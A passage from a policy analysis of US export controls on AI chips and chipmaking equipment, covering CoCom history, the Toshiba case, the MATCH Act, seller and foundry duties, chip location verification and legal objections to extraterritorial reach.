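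A side payment or a penalty can keep a country in a joint restriction if it is worth more than the 2 the country would gain by leaving. Shared fear can have the same effect. If both countries valued the security at 7, each would do better restricting together than selling alone. But restricting alone would still be the worst result, so each would want proof that the other was restricting too.

Compensation can make cooperation worthwhile for a partner that values the security less than the United States does. Suppose the United States values it at 8 and the partner at 2. Once the United States restricts exports, the partner loses 4 by joining in, while the United States gains 8. Compensation worth between 4 and 8 would leave both better off. If China threatens the partner with retaliation, the minimum compensation rises. A threat worth 3 would raise it from 4 to 7, and one worth more than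 4 would leave no deal that suits both sides.

The numbers are invented, but advocates of joint controls do propose similar incentives. Wolf suggested lower trade barriers and better access to the American market for countries that take part. In a separate statement, *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, he accepted that allies will impose new kinds of control only if they believe their own security requires it.

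### CoCom and the Toshiba sales

The United States and its allies faced the same problem in the Cold War. From 1950 they coordinated their export controls against communist countries through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, an informal body that met in Paris. By 1953 its members were Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. According to China-US Focus, a website on China-US relations, the other members at first accepted American proposals to restrict hundreds of items, from common metals to advanced electronics.

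CoCom had no treaty or police force. Its members agreed on common lists by consensus, so any of them could block an addition. If a government wanted to let a company ship a listed item to a communist country, it asked the other members for an exception, which any of them could refuse. Each government then issued its own licences and prosecuted its own companies.

A determined CoCom member could abandon a restriction without consensus. In the early 1950s, CoCom restricted the export of more goods to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade, and in 1957 it announced it would drop the extra restrictions whether or not the United States agreed. Most other members soon followed, while the United States kept its own embargo.

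The best-known breach of CoCom rules involved companies in two member countries. Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company about half owned by the electronics group Toshiba, sold the Soviet Union large computer-controlled milling machines in the early 1980s. The machines could shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms manufacturer, supplied the controllers. CoCom rules barred the sale, but Toshiba Machine had told the Japanese government the equipment was a simpler type that needed no CoCom approval.

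A Japanese trader who had worked on the deal revealed it to CoCom in late 1985. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denials. After American pressure, Japanese police made arrests in 1987. A court later fined the company two million yen, a small sum compared with the contract's value, and gave two executives suspended prison sentences.

Congress reacted much more harshly. In 1988 it barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company from selling to the United States for three years, and stopped the US government from buying from their parent companies. By then both Japan and Norway had strengthened their export laws. It is less certain how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, because its submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived.

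The Toshiba case supports the argument for host enforcement, since only Japanese police could make the arrests and seize documents in Japan. But Japan already had the right rule when the machines were exported. Its officials believed a false description of the machines, and they acted firmly only after an informant and an angry ally made it hard not to.

### An offer to countries outside CoCom

Traders could also evade CoCom's controls through countries that did not belong to it. A trader could buy a computer in West Germany, ship it to Austria or Singapore and then sell it to the Soviet bloc. In 1985 the United States therefore amended the Export Administration Act to offer non-members the same treatment as CoCom members in export licensing if they adopted controls that were comparable in practice. Switzerland, Finland, South Korea and Singapore were among the countries that negotiated such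 arrangements.

These systems commonly used import certificates. Before the seller shipped a controlled product, the buyer obtained a certificate from its own government and promised not to re-export the goods without permission. Customs officials could later confirm that the goods had arrived. The exporting country got a government document rather than only the buyer's promise, and the buyer's country got faster access to American technology. Confirming arrival did not prove that the goods stayed, so the system still depended on local inspectors.

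CoCom closed in 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary and has 42 members, as CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* explains. The members agree on a list of items, which each country controls under its own law. Wassenaar is badly suited to restricting chip exports to China. Its founding document rules out measures against any particular state, and Russia, a member, can block any change. CSIS also reports that a new item can take up to three years to reach the list.

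Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed that technologically advanced democracies form an additional body, whose controls could name countries and buyers as well as products. Members would have to give their export agencies enough legal power and staff. In return, most American extraterritorial controls would not apply to exports from their territory. The Jamestown Foundation (2023), a Washington research institute, also called for a new CoCom with effective means of enforcement.

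Wolf and Weinstein's main evidence was the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Within months, the United States and its partners imposed similar controls on Russia and exempted each other from much of the paperwork. By May 2023 Wolf counted 38 countries in the group. Agreement was unusually easy in this case because the war alarmed most of those governments at once. China-US Focus objects that the Soviet Union was never as important to the allies' economies as China is now. With China, the allies have more sales to lose and are not all worried about the same threat.

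### How the Netherlands and Japan joined

Lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, are the main example of joint controls on China. Only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which factories need for the most advanced chips. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that the Dutch government, under heavy American pressure, blocked ASML's first sale of such a machine to China in 2019. That decision was effective without a coalition because no rival could fill the order.

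The American controls of October 2022 covered much more equipment, including types that Japanese and Dutch companies also made. CSIS cites an American official who told Reuters that the controls would lose effect over time if other countries did not join. The three governments reportedly reached an informal understanding in Washington in January 2023, but they have never published it.

Japan then required licences for 23 types of chip-making equipment under a 1949 foreign trade law, without naming China. In June 2023 the Netherlands, also without naming China, required licences for further machines under a provision of EU law that lets member states act for reasons of public security.

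The 2023 rules show that the two governments can control some items that are not on the Wassenaar list, although CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* (2026) asserts that they cannot. The earlier CSIS study describes both sets of rules as controls on equipment outside the traditional regimes, and concludes that a lack of legal authority alone does not explain allies' failure to match American rules.

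The new controls still left gaps. Wolf predicted in 2023 that Dutch and Japanese companies would keep selling products and services to China that their American competitors could not, because allied laws did not reach as far. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, says the delay between the American controls and the fuller Dutch ones also gave Chinese companies about two years to stockpile machines.

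Many of those purchases were immersion machines, which use deep ultraviolet light and place water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. They are older than extreme ultraviolet machines, but a factory can use them to produce advanced chips by exposing the same layer of a chip several times. ASML shipped 129 immersion machines of the most useful type in 2024. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that about 90 of them went to Chinese buyers, assuming that China's 70% share of the wider category also applied to this type.

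Washington got the Dutch to take over some of the licensing. In October 2023 the United States claimed authority over exports of certain ASML immersion machines with any American content to advanced chip plants, unless the exporting country controlled those machines itself. The Netherlands added two such models to its own control list in September 2024. ASML then told investors that it would apply to The Hague for licences instead of Washington, according to *Amuse on X's Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill* (2026), an opinion newsletter.

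BIS used the same approach on a larger scale in December 2024, when it extended the foreign direct product rule to chip-making tools. It exempted tools shipped from more than 30 listed countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, from licensing. The exemption was based on the idea that governments with comparable controls could license the tools themselves. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list, so a tool from a factory in Singapore could need an American licence when a similar one from Japan did not.

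BIS had offered a related incentive that September. Countries that adopted equivalent controls on certain advanced products could receive them from the United States without individual licences, under a framework for like-minded countries described in CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*. Both measures revived the bargain of 1985. But exempt countries' controls had to be only "comparable" to American ones, so Chinese companies could still buy some equipment from those countries that American companies could not sell them.

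### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress who want to close that gap introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in April 2026. It would give allies a deadline to match American controls on chip-making equipment, and apply American law to companies from allies that missed it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) would give American agencies 90 days to identify the most important tools and Chinese chip plants. They would start talks with allies at once, and report to Congress within 120 days on progress and on any further incentives that allies needed. After 240 days they would have to certify that every allied supplier country had adopted controls with the "same practical effect", or list the countries that had not. The Commerce Department could extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days.

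Tools from a country on that list would then come under American controls, and BIS could remove the country's exemptions. Washington could lift the controls if the country later adopted matching rules, but would have to reimpose them if the country then weakened those rules. The law would expire after five years.

The Senate proposal allows 150 days, with a possible extension of up to 90, so an ally would have at most about eight months, compared with about ten under the House version. According to Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*, the Senate proposal would require American action only if diplomacy had failed and further delay would materially harm US security.

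The bill would extend existing restrictions to most of the immersion machines that ASML can still sell to China. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese factories already have at least 340 deep ultraviolet machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, uses some of them to make AI processors for Huawei. This is expensive because only about 40% of the chips are usable, compared with the usual 80%.

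Banning new sales would leave those 340 machines running, which is why the bill also covers servicing. The machines need specialist maintenance about every six months, often from ASML. The American Enterprise Institute argues that without a limit on servicing, China could keep its machines in use indefinitely. Opponents reply that Chinese companies would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn how they work. But *New Momentum, Old Problems* puts domestic lithography production at only about 1% of China's needs. A servicing ban would therefore probably hurt Chinese factories for some time, even if it also sped up the search for substitutes.

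ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October that the restrictions would hasten the development of competing Chinese technology. John Moolenaar, the House China committee chairman, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that Beijing would use the machines to build its own industry and push ASML out of the market anyway. Dassen's argument implies that continued sales slow China's effort to replace ASML, while Moolenaar thinks they help it. Local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Both can find support in this trend, because many foreign sales stayed legal while restrictions tightened.

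The Dutch government openly opposes the bill and has called its reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 25 November the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, told reporters in Beijing that the government was working to stop the bill from passing. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. IO+ reports that up to $9 billion in sales could be at risk, and that new Chinese decrees threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could then be punished by either China or the United States for obeying the other.

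*New Momentum, Old Problems* objects that the bill is a mandate instead of a negotiated partnership. It also doubts that BIS could run the talks, since the bureau has lost experienced negotiators and cut back its staff's contacts with foreign governments. This is a serious problem because the bill would start a countdown on the day it takes effect. Gregory Allen of CSIS told the 2025 House hearing that joint controls took a long time even when the Biden administration pursued them aggressively.

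Still, allies have often moved under American pressure, as the Dutch did in 2019 and Japan did after the Toshiba sales. The MATCH Act makes the threat more believable by taking away much of the administration's freedom to back down, but this also leaves American negotiators less room to accept a partial offer. The bill is vague about what allies would receive in return, apart from relief from the American controls.

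The MATCH Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last committee chair whose consent the sponsors needed had agreed to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. Congress had not yet voted on the final package. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

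### From a few toolmakers to many resellers

AI chips are harder to control than the machines that make them. A few countries produce the most important chipmaking equipment, so a deal among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan can cover most of the market. A lithography machine is also hard to hide from its maker, whose engineers have to keep visiting it. A server containing AI chips needs no such visits, and a trader in almost any country can resell it.

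The more countries that could resell chips, the harder it is to get all of them to join a control. Suppose six countries each have 1 unit of resale business. If five of them shut the trade down and all the buyers move to the sixth, that country has all 6 units. The last country to join therefore gives up six times as much business as the first, and buyers can still get chips through it until it agrees.

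However, Washington can offer these countries more than it can offer the Netherlands. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, and a government that wants large data centres cannot easily buy equivalents from a European or Japanese supplier. The United States can promise easier access to chips in return for enforcement, as it promised Singapore easier access to technology in the 1980s. It can also threaten to withhold chips. The licence reviews under the remote-access rule already work partly this way.

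A host country can also help without copying all of American export law. If its police and customs officers can investigate false shipping documents, check whether servers are still where the importer said they would be, and share what they find, they can stop some diversion under ordinary fraud and customs laws. They cannot use those laws against a company that truthfully declares a sale that local law permits, so the host needs its own export control to stop such sales.

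## The case for placing duties on sellers and on the chip itself

Small resellers of AI chips are scattered around the world, but they get most of their stock from a few large suppliers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) traces the usual routes from designers such as Nvidia, through server makers such as Dell and a handful of big distributors, to many small trading firms. Supporters of seller duties want the large companies to do most of the checking, because American officials can question and fine them. They also want the chips to provide evidence of their location. If both measures worked, it would matter less who the buyer was or how thoroughly local police investigated.

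BIS also has too few people to do the checking itself. Avellar and Grunewald think even the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency in fiscal year 2027 would not fully close the gap. They therefore favour methods that companies and independent auditors can carry out.

### What a seller has to know

Many duties under the EAR depend on what the seller knows about the buyer and the intended use. BIS defines knowledge to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer this awareness if a seller consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

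Under BIS's "Know Your Customer" guidance, a seller has to look for red flags in the information it receives in the normal course of business. If there are none, it can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If there is a red flag, the seller must ask about it, and can go ahead with the sale if the explanation is good. Otherwise, it should either drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. A company that ships anyway risks a finding that it knew about the violation.

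A company can't protect itself by telling sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods will go. BIS calls this "self-blinding" and usually treats it as an aggravating factor. A single employee's knowledge can also count as the company's.

General red flags include a buyer who turns down routine installation, or a freight forwarder listed as the final destination. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds some specific to AI chips, such as a customer who received no advanced chips before October 2022, or a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling. BIS advises suppliers to get written confirmation from the data centre and, ideally, to visit it or send an independent auditor.

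Suppose a Singapore company founded in 2023 orders 64 servers with eight H100s each and gives a freight forwarder's address. The seller asks where the servers will run, and the buyer names a data centre in Johor. Each server can draw about 10 kilowatts, so the order needs about 640 kilowatts before cooling. If the data centre has only 200 kilowatts to spare, the red flag remains and the seller should not ship. But if the buyer supplies a convincing forged letter saying the data centre has a full megawatt available, and nothing else looks wrong, the seller may proceed. Prosecutors in Singapore have charged three men over alleged false statements to server suppliers about end users.

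The duty also weakens with each resale. Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller's customers do, unless they knew the reseller meant to divert the chips. The reseller is liable, but its records are abroad. Avellar and Grunewald therefore conclude that checks on export documents work mainly for direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries.

BIS has begun to make more aggressive use of its full definition of knowledge, which includes being aware that something is highly probable. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes a settlement based on that kind of awareness rather than on proof of actual knowledge. This gives sellers a stronger reason to investigate doubtful orders, although it does not help them recognise a good forgery.

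A seller can also act much faster than a court. In the Megaspeed case, Nvidia cut off the company the month after investigators asked for its sales records, according to the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). Nvidia didn't need a warrant or Singapore's help to do this. But the investigation had begun the year before, which suggests that Nvidia's own checks had not been enough to end the relationship.

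### The Sophgo dies

The best-known failure of seller checks involved dies, the bare pieces of silicon that carry a chip's circuits. A foundry can ship dies to another company, which packages one or more of them with memory to make a finished processor.

In 2023 and 2024 the Taiwanese foundry TSMC made dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The House Select Committee on China (2026) values the wafers at roughly $500 million and alleges that Sophgo ordered them as if for its own products, then diverted them to Huawei. TSMC could not lawfully make such chips for Huawei, because the foreign direct product rule had covered Huawei's designs since 2020.

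In October 2024 TechInsights, a private Canadian research company, took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, estimated that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably gone to Huawei. Verdict reports that the US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

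The Japan Times (2025) cited two unnamed people who said that TSMC could pay $1 billion or more to settle an American investigation, about twice the value of the wafers. The hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 over sales to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, or roughly a quarter of the sales' value. In August 2026 the House committee still described TSMC's penalty as potential. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that both sides deny the allegation that TSMC supplied Huawei through Sophgo.

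In this case, TSMC lacked reliable information about what the dies were for. Sophgo was openly Chinese and Taiwan supported the restrictions on Huawei, so neither a hidden nationality nor an unwilling host government explains what happened.

BIS (2025) later explained why a foundry might not find out. The agency's existing red flag for foundries applied only to products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory in AI processors. Chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the legal performance limits. Contracts could forbid a foundry from analysing a customer's design files. Once the dies had left the foundry, another company could combine them into something more powerful.

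### The foundry rule

In January 2025 BIS reversed the burden of proof for foundries and packaging companies that export advanced logic chips. It presumes that any such chip made with a "16/14 nanometre" or more advanced process is a restricted data-centre chip that needs a licence for any destination. Because many ordinary phone and computer chips are also made this way, the rule provides three ways to rebut the presumption.

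One is to have a trusted designer. BIS published an initial list of 33 approved designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. Other designers could count as "authorized" if they were headquartered in Taiwan or certain partner countries, had no parent company in China or another D:5 country, and agreed to give the foundry information about themselves, which the foundry must pass to BIS every quarter.

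A foundry can also rebut the presumption by packaging the chip itself, outside China and the other D:5 countries, and attesting that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors. A packaging company on a separate BIS list can make the same attestation instead. The limit for products without high-bandwidth memory rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

The foundry estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the die's area by the number its process can fit into each square millimetre. A die of 300 square millimetres with 90 million transistors in each one has about 27 billion, which is under the limit. If a packaging company puts two of these dies into one processor, the total is 54 billion and the presumption stands. This is why BIS accepts the count only from a company that packages the product and can see everything in it.

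Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer, because it is Chinese. TSMC would have needed a licence to send it unpackaged dies, whatever Sophgo said about them. A front company in a partner country would have a better chance of getting the dies, since it could seek authorised status. To make that harder, the foundry must complete a vetting form on each such designer and investigate any unresolved warning sign.

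BIS planned to tighten the authorised category in April 2026, but its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December 2026. After that, authorised status will be open only to designers that have applied for full approval, and it will last 180 days from the application.

For more than a year it was unclear whether the licence requirement behind the foundry rule still applied, because it came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS was no longer enforcing. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a July 2026 letter that BIS had accidentally removed the part that made the foundry rule work (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). The following month, John Moolenaar of the House committee asked BIS to confirm that the rule was still in force, adding that, to the committee's knowledge,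 TSMC and other foundries had kept following it.

The April extension of a deadline in the foundry rule suggests that BIS also thought the rule was still in force. The doubt seems to have ended in November, when BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. Lawyers at Holland & Knight, writing about the new rules, describe the foundry licence requirement as current law.

### Timing a chip's reply

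The foundry rule covers chips as they leave the factory. Some researchers want to use the chips themselves to find out where they go later.

Advanced AI chips already contain a unique cryptographic key. A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, can send a chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, which proves that this particular chip replied. The landmark measures how long the exchange took.

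Light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so only half of the round-trip time counts towards the distance:

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × (round-trip time ÷ 2)

If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. The chip is therefore within 200 × 5 = 1,000 kilometres of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and network equipment adds delay.

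Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 kilometres away, so a reply over fibre from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip that replies in 10 milliseconds cannot be in Shenzhen. It could be in Singapore, Johor or parts of Indonesia, and the measurement does not show which.

A slow reply proves much less, because a chip that takes 40 milliseconds to answer could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, in Shenzhen for instance, or in Johor on a congested network. The test can therefore confirm that a chip is near a landmark, but not that it has left. To make the test useful, the rules would have to require owners to produce a fast reply and treat repeated failure as a reason to investigate.

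The landmark's position also matters. Guangzhou is only about 800 kilometres from Hanoi, so a chip that replies to a landmark in Hanoi within 10 milliseconds could still be in southern China. A reply within 1 millisecond would rule that out, because it puts the chip within 100 kilometres of the landmark, short of the Chinese border. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend dense networks of landmarks near places with a high risk of diversion.

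### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Researchers have built a basic version of this system for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing its own version, which estimates a chip's location from communication delays with servers that Nvidia runs. It will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100.

Nvidia presents the software as opt-in. An honest data centre could use it to reassure a supplier, but a smuggler would leave it off. It would be more useful if suppliers made it a condition of sale. A supplier that then saw a customer's chips disappear from Johor would have a red flag that it could not lawfully ignore. Some companies may not want location data for that reason, since they would have to follow it up.

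The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require a location-verification mechanism on advanced AI chips for export, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the law takes effect. Measuring network delay is one candidate technique. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, and Avellar and Grunewald still described such legislation as under consideration in September.

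### Combining several checks

Avellar and Grunewald examined ten methods that they think the government or companies could introduce within about a year. The table shows six of them, with the authors' ratings of how effective each would be.

| Method | What it can establish | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Whether the chips are in the building | High | Expensive, and staff can stage it |
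| Random return request | Whether the owner can still produce a particular chip | High | Needs a register of chips and their owners |
| Network delay | Whether a running chip is near a landmark | High | Does not work in transit or storage |
| Remote video inspection | Whether the chips appear to be on site | Medium | Faked video |
| Enhanced customer checks | Whether a buyer has hidden links to a restricted company | Medium | Only screens buyers before the sale |
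| Export documents | Whether the paperwork is consistent | Low | Forgery |

These ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's judgments, and nobody has yet tested the newer methods against smugglers on a large scale. They recommend combining methods, with delay checks running continuously and inspectors visiting when something looks wrong.

A random return request requires no inspector. BIS would pick a chip by its serial number and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Suppose a company has bought 1,000 chips and secretly sold 200 of them. If BIS asks for ten at random, the chance that at least one is missing is about 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. The disruption would be small, since data centres already replace faulty chips. One study of 1,056 Nvidia chips found that about 0.45% needed replacing each year.

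Inspections can fail even when officials get inside. In a 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, prosecutors allege that the conspirators set up non-working replica servers with the manufacturer's labels to hide that the real ones had gone to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. The allegations remain unproven. A dummy server that passed a visual check still could not sign a landmark's message with the missing chip's key.

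### Cost, tampering and trust

The software and servers for location checks would be fairly cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million for development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives a total of under $1 million over several years. Both cite the same study by Brass and Aarne, so they must have read it differently. Even $12.5 million a year is less than a tenth of the value of the chips in the Operation Gatekeeper case. Customer checks are a bigger burden, especially for small resellers without compliance staff.

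Tampering is a more serious objection. An owner can easily slow a chip's replies to hide its location. Making a distant chip look close is harder, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that faster private connections could help. They also warn that anyone who controlled a landmark could falsify its measurements. The 200-kilometre figure also assumes ordinary fibre. Radio signals travel at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a strict limit for a 10-millisecond reply would be about 1,500 kilometres.

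Supporters reply that a check can be useful even if it can be beaten, as long as it makes smuggling more expensive. Ansari similarly proposes that governments aim for chips that reveal tampering rather than chips that resist every attack. Ansari rates software delay checks as feasible in the near term, but thinks versions with strong physical protection still need research.

Some buyers may suspect that a chip able to report its location can also do other things. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, and Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors. A delay check does not need access to a customer's data or the power to switch a chip off, but some proposals include that power. Ansari describes "region locking", which would disable a chip if nobody could verify its location, and expects many governments to reject any system that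 lets another country shut down their computers.

Nvidia loses no lawful sales if Chinese smugglers distrust its chips, but it could if the distrust spreads to customers in Malaysia or the Gulf, or to the Chinese companies that BIS may now allow to buy H200s. Promising not to include an off-switch would only partly reassure these customers, because Nvidia could add functions later through software updates.

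Location checks cannot detect renting. If a Chinese developer rents H100s in Johor, the chips stay where they should be and pass every check. Ansari reports that software can recognise AI training with 95% accuracy when the cloud provider cooperates, but researchers have not systematically tested it on users who disguise their work. The software would also reveal only the type of work, not the customer's identity.

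To control rentals, supporters have to go back to duties on companies. The remote-access rule already requires suppliers to find out how data centres check their customers. Avellar and Grunewald would also audit how much computing power a cloud company provides to each customer, a measure they rate as moderately effective. Such audits can enforce a limit on rentals only where the law sets one, as the remote-access rule now does for large rentals.

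## The case against such wide reach: law, sovereignty and cost

Supporters of these measures assume that Washington has the right to decide what happens to a chip after a foreign company has bought it. Some lawyers doubt that international law, or even American law, allows this for every product. Foreign governments have objected for decades that such rules make their companies carry out American policy. Chip companies add that very wide controls will make the United States lose the markets that give it influence.

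### The grounds for regulating conduct abroad

Customary international law, the unwritten law that comes from what states do and accept, lets a state make rules only for conduct with which it has a "genuine connection". The American law professor William Dodge (2023), in *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)*, lists six traditional grounds for such a connection.

| Ground | What a state may regulate | Fit with the chip rules |
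|---|---|---|
| Territory | People, goods and conduct inside its borders | Covers a shipment from California, but not a resale from Singapore to Malaysia |
| Nationality | Its own citizens and companies abroad | Covers an American engineer in Shanghai, but not a Singaporean reseller |
| Effects | Foreign conduct with substantial effects at home | Weak, because a resale in Johor has no direct effect in the United States |
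| Harm to nationals | Certain foreign conduct that harms its citizens | Poor, because the sale harms no particular American |
| Protective principle | Foreign conduct against its security or a few other vital interests | The main American justification, and a disputed one |
| Universal jurisdiction | A few offences that concern all states, such as piracy | None |

Many of the American controls have a secure legal basis. BIS can rely on territory when it stops a shipment from leaving the United States, and on nationality when it regulates what Americans do in China. Dodge also defends the Entity List where it cuts foreign companies off from exports from the United States, because no foreign company has a right to American goods.

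The foreign direct product rule is harder to justify. When a Singaporean company sells a Taiwanese-made server to a Malaysian one, the seller, the buyer and the goods are all foreign. The only connection to the United States is the American technology used to make the server's chip. Dodge finds no traditional ground for jurisdiction that covers such a sale, and doubts that the origin of technology is a genuine connection.

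Voetelink (2023), who teaches law at the Netherlands Defence Academy, argues instead in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law* that the protective principle can in theory justify the product rules. But he wants Washington to give better reasons each time it uses the rules.

They disagree partly because it is unclear what counts as conduct against a state's security. In the standard examples, such as espionage and counterfeiting the state's money, the offender attacks the state itself. A reseller who sends servers to Shanghai usually just wants a profit. Supporters of the rules therefore have to argue that the danger from the chips' final use is enough for the sale to count, whatever the reseller intended. That is easier to argue if the user is a weapons laboratory than a video game company.

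Customary law also depends on whether other states object. Dodge observed in 2023 that China had protested against the chip rules but Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had not. Their silence helps the American case, because the rules cover factories and toolmakers in those places. The Dutch government has since opposed the MATCH Act, which may weaken that case, at least for chip-making tools.

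### Rules about the buyer instead of the product

Teter's objection is narrower than Dodge's and applies only to the versions of the foreign direct product rule that restrict almost any product sold to certain listed companies. Teter thinks these versions probably break international law already or soon will. International courts rarely second-guess a state's view of its own security, so a rule that names dangerous products, as the advanced-computing version does, is defensible even if it covers many buyers.

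The Seagate case is Teter's main example. Seagate used machines in Singapore to coat hard disks. It had been free to send the machines there, and it could sell the drives to most customers without a licence. But the machines were products of controlled American technology, so selling the same drives to Huawei was a violation. By this logic, Teter writes, the rule could stop a listed Chinese company from buying a French robot vacuum cleaner.

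In 2019 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel ruled on Russian restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine. It held that each state may generally define its own essential security interests but must do so in good faith, and may not relabel an ordinary trade interest as a security interest.

Teter doubts that the widest American rules pass this test. Washington lets the same goods go to almost everyone else, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule in return for a Chinese pause on rare-earth controls. The Affiliates Rule is also poorly matched to the danger of diversion. It covers a company owned half by British investors and half by fifty listed companies with 1% each, even though no listed company controls it, but not one in which a single listed company owns 49% and thousands of small shareholders own the rest.

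Neither point proves bad faith. An ordinary hard drive can be useful to a company that builds surveillance systems, so the buyer sometimes matters more than the product. Rare earths go into missiles and fighter jets as well as cars, so a government that gives up an ownership rule to get them could still be acting for security reasons.

Most of this criticism does not apply to Nvidia's chips. If a court struck down the versions of the rule based on the buyer, BIS would lose its authority over sales of foreign-made car sensors to Huawei but keep its authority over an H100 that a Singaporean company resells to Malaysia. Its authority over the H100 comes from the advanced-computing version.

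### The 2018 statute and the courts

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the president control "items subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". Since 1804, American courts have interpreted unclear statutes as consistent with international law where possible. Teter argues that, read this way, the act gives BIS no power over products outside US jurisdiction under international law. The act also provides that export controls the United States imposes alone "should be limited" to protecting specific security and foreign policy interests.

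A company would struggle to win with this argument. It would have to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers and broken a clear and mandatory prohibition, and "should be limited" does not sound mandatory. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington compared such claims to a "Hail Mary" pass, a desperate long throw in American football. In another case that year, a Chinese textile company challenged its place on the Entity List, and the court read the 2018 act very broadly.

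Foreign governments have even less chance of a successful legal challenge. The International Court of Justice cannot hear a case against the United States over these rules without American consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued. A WTO panel could hear a complaint, but the losing side could stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing it, because the United States has blocked the appointment of judges to the appeals body. In American courts, sovereign immunity protects the US government from suits by foreign states. Teter concludes that any restraint will probably have to come from the US government itself.

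The remote-access rule may be easier to challenge. The 2018 act covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items, but renting out remote access to chips is a service. BIS's support for the unpassed Remote Access Security Act suggested that BIS needed more authority. WilmerHale adds that BIS tells data centres already serving Chinese companies to get a licence without identifying which prohibition the licence would exempt them from.

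BIS can answer that it is still controlling hardware, because it treats a change of end use as a transfer. An agency's support for a bill also does not prove that it lacks the power in question, since it may only want to remove doubt about that power. BIS's defence is strongest for new shipments, where it can set conditions before the hardware leaves the supplier, and weakest against an operator that bought its chips years ago without such conditions. That operator could at least challenge a fine in court, because the act allows judicial review of civil penalties.

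### The Siberian pipeline

America's closest allies objected to such wide reach on grounds of sovereignty in 1982. Western European companies had contracts to supply equipment for a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to their own countries. After Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, President Reagan blamed Moscow and stopped American companies from supplying the project. On 22 June 1982 the Commerce Department extended the ban to foreign companies that Americans owned or controlled, and to many foreign products based on American technical data. The ban covered even contracts that companies had already signed.

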